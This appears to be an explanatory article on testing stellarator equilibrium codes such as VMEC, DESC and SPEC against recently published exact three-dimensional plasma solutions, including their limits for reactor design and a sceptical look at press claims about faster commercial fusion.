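### Comparing a code with an exact answer

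Developers have had exact solutions for axisymmetric plasmas since the 1960s. For asymmetric plasmas, they mostly had to compare codes with one another or with simpler cases. In *Verification of the Shafranov shift in free-boundary VMEC, DESC, and SPEC calculations*, Hudson, Panici and colleagues ran all three codes on a plasma with rotating elliptical surfaces. When the plasma had no pressure, they could check the results against the magnetic field produced by the wires. *Systematic comparison of VMEC and HINT equilibrium calculations for finite-β LHD plasmas* (Civit-Bertran, Suzuki and Futatani, 2026) compares VMEC with HINT, which doesn't assume nested surfaces, for plasmas in Japan's Large Helical Device (LHD) with beta on the axis of up to 5 per cent. Comparisons between codes show where they disagree, but not which is right, and two codes can also agree on a wrong answer.

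An exact solution removes that doubt. Landreman published scripts confirming that numerically computed equilibria match his formulas, though his paper gives no figures for the remaining errors. His worked example, with ε = 1/2 and ι = 2, shows what such a comparison involves. In the table, s is the fraction of the magnetic flux inside a given surface.

| Quantity | Exact value | Role in the test |
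|---|---|---|
| Outer surface | ψ = 1/64 | Input |
| Magnetic flux the long way round | 0.0425 | Input |
| Pressure | (1 − s)/32 | Input |
| ι | 2 on every surface | Input |
| Magnetic axis | Radius 0.866, height from −0.25 to 0.25 | Compare with output |
| Field where the axis crosses the x-axis | (0, 0.866, 0.5) | Compare with output |
| Average field strength (volavgB in VMEC) | 0.944 | Compare with output |
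| Average beta (betatotal in VMEC) | 0.0351 | Compare with output |

A developer can then refine the calculation, for example by adding more waves, and check whether the errors shrink. The nested surfaces certainly exist in this plasma, so any remaining unbalanced force comes from the calculation, whereas in a real stellarator it could also come from islands that the code cannot represent.

The outer surface and the total flux completely determine the field when there is no pressure, but Elmacioglu and colleagues note that different equilibria with pressure can share the same outer surface. In some tokamak calculations, the core bends into a helix while the outer surface stays axisymmetric. A code that misses the exact solution may therefore have found another valid one, and a developer would have to rule this out before looking for a programming error.

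Sengupta and colleagues ran such tests in October on two of their own vacuum fields. Away from the magnetic axis, VMEC's error in ι fell to a few hundred-thousandths as they refined the calculation. Next to the axis, it stayed between 0.001 and 0.003 however fine the calculation was, which suggests that the error comes from the method rather than from insufficient resolution. Physicists already knew of this weakness, but with an exact field the group could measure it directly. On one of the two fields, the VMEC2000 version did not reach a solution.

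DESC and SPEC were far more accurate, with errors of at most about two ten-millionths. However, DESC started from the exact surfaces and SPEC received the exact position of the axis, so the results show that these codes can represent the right answer very accurately, but not that they would find it from a rough first guess.

Another Princeton test followed in November. In *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits*, Bhattacharjee, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) constructed plasmas whose pressure along the magnetic field differs from their pressure across it. DESC, again starting from the exact solution, reproduced two of them with errors near one part in a hundred million.

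In both tests, the groups used their own solutions. No code developer seems to have published a test of Google DeepMind's October solutions by early December.

### Coefficients that symmetry sets to zero

The October solutions fill a gap in these tests. A code describes a flux surface by its distance R from the vertical axis and its height Z, as functions of two angles. In a stellarator-symmetric plasma, reversing the sign of both angles leaves R unchanged and flips the sign of Z, so R contains only cosine waves and Z only sine waves. The other half of the coefficients are zero, so codes usually leave them out to save time.

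In one calculation by Elmacioglu and colleagues, R has 595 coefficients with this symmetry and would have 1,183 without it at the same resolution. A symmetric example won't normally reveal a mistake in the code that handles the other 588.

Such mistakes are a realistic worry because developers have put less work into the code for plasmas that lack stellarator symmetry. VMEC++, a modern rewrite of VMEC, did not support these plasmas when it first appeared. krystophny (2025), a contributor to the project, proposed adding support, including a new module for the forces, a better search for the magnetic axis, and correct initialization of the arrays that hold the extra boundary coefficients.

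Developers could already make some of the missing coefficients nonzero by turning an older, symmetric solution through an arbitrary angle about the vertical axis. But the plasma is still the same, and the new coefficients follow from the old ones by a simple rule. The solutions of Issan and colleagues are asymmetric in themselves, and their constants τ₀ and τ₁ let a developer increase the asymmetry gradually from zero and see when a code begins to fail.

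The main remaining gap is the number of field periods. The October solutions have two, while the November paper by Issan and colleagues lists three for the American design NCSX, four for HSX and TJ-II, five for Wendelstein 7-X and ten for LHD. A code calculates one period and takes the number of periods as an input, so a test with two still covers most of the program. Elmacioglu and colleagues note that devices with few periods usually need more detail along the ring, so the test may even be demanding in that respect.

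The November formulas work for any number of periods, but all the plasmas they describe have stellarator symmetry. No published formula describes a plasma that has pressure and three or more periods but lacks this symmetry.

### Perfect surfaces, in principle

Theorists now know that the assumption behind VMEC and DESC holds exactly for some asymmetric plasmas with both pressure and twist. The smooth asymmetric rings that Lortz constructed in 1970 could not settle this because they have pressure but no twist. Landreman calls this certainty "reassuring" for the stellarator concept. Most of that reassurance came from the September papers. The October paper extends it to plasmas without stellarator symmetry, which hardly any stellarator designers have wanted so far.

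The assumption can still be wrong for any particular design. The exact solutions have special shapes, and they don't show that Wendelstein 7-X or a future reactor has perfect surfaces. Designers still have to look for islands, for example by following field lines or running a code like SPEC.

It is also unclear how well perfect surfaces would survive small errors in the coils. Sengupta and colleagues leave this question open for their vacuum fields. The family with ι = 2 may be especially sensitive to such errors, because islands form on rational surfaces and every surface in that family is rational.

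Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise another limitation. A stellarator starts with only the field of its coils, called a vacuum field, and the pressure rises as the plasma heats up. Nobody has shown that the solutions of Landreman or of Issan and colleagues can be reached this way from a vacuum field in the same ring. In their formulas, the constants that set the ring's shape also set beta, so raising the pressure from zero would also change the shape.

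The plasmas of Bhattacharjee and colleagues do have this connection. They start from an exact vacuum field and multiply it by a number f that is constant along each field line. This changes the magnetic force, and a suitable difference between the pressures along and across the field exactly compensates for the change. The surfaces and ι stay the same. A reactor needs a pressure that falls towards the wall, but in these plasmas the average of the two pressures is the same everywhere, including at the edge, so something outside the plasma has to hold it in.

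### What a reactor would still need

Issan and colleagues do not examine the stability of their October solutions. The rings with any number of field periods, which nearly the same team published a month later, are unstable. Asymmetry isn't necessarily the cause, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that some of their asymmetric plasmas are stable in a fluid model with a fixed boundary. They found that no movement inside the boundary can lower the energy if the pressure along the field is at least as high as the pressure across it. This result doesn't apply to the October solutions, which have the same pressure in all directions.

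The paper doesn't calculate particle orbits. Sengupta and colleagues write that "nested magnetic surfaces confine field lines, not particles". Stellarator designers therefore aim for quasisymmetry or for omnigeneity, a weaker property which requires only that a trapped particle's drift across the surfaces averages to zero as it bounces back and forth. Experiments on Wendelstein 7-X have shown that optimising the field this way reduces heat losses. Nobody has optimised the October solutions this way, and their few adjustable constants leave little room to do so.

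Someone would also have to find coils outside the plasma whose currents produce the right field at its surface, because the formulas give only the field inside. Sengupta and colleagues have not yet found such coils even for their vacuum fields, where the plasma contributes nothing to the field. The plasma in the October solutions also carries the kind of current that stellarators are meant to avoid.

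The equilibrium equations don't describe heat transport. They take the pressure as given, but in a real plasma it depends on the heating power and on how fast heat escapes, much of it through turbulence. A reactor design would also have to account for the wall, the tritium supply and the conversion of the neutrons' energy into electricity, none of which the paper covers.

### Will it speed up commercial fusion?

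Issan and colleagues do not claim that the result will bring commercial fusion power sooner or remove the cost of repeated experiments, although Techgear wrote that it should do both.

Better tests could plausibly lead to better machines. A developer who finds and corrects an error in a code gets more accurate equilibria, which later calculations depend on. Panici and colleagues found that DESC satisfied the force balance more accurately than VMEC, especially near the axis, and that its measures of stability also agreed better with known formulas. A designer with a more accurate code is less likely to choose a shape that turns out to be unstable. But the benefit is indirect, and probably small for the October solutions, since most designs have the symmetry that these solutions lack. Nobody has published an estimate of the time or money they could save.

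The claim about experiments is weaker. Physicists already use codes to compare designs before they build anything, so any savings from replacing trial and error with calculation began long before 2026. An exact solution can show that a code solves its equations correctly, but researchers need experiments to find out whether those equations describe a real plasma well enough. They also need experiments to measure turbulence, heat losses and damage to the wall.

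The plasma physicists who have cited the new solutions are much more cautious than Techgear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list them among results that sharpen the question of which equilibria exist, without mentioning power plants. They describe their own plasmas as "a step closer to physical realizability", but write that it is still an open question whether such states can be observed in experiments or in nature.
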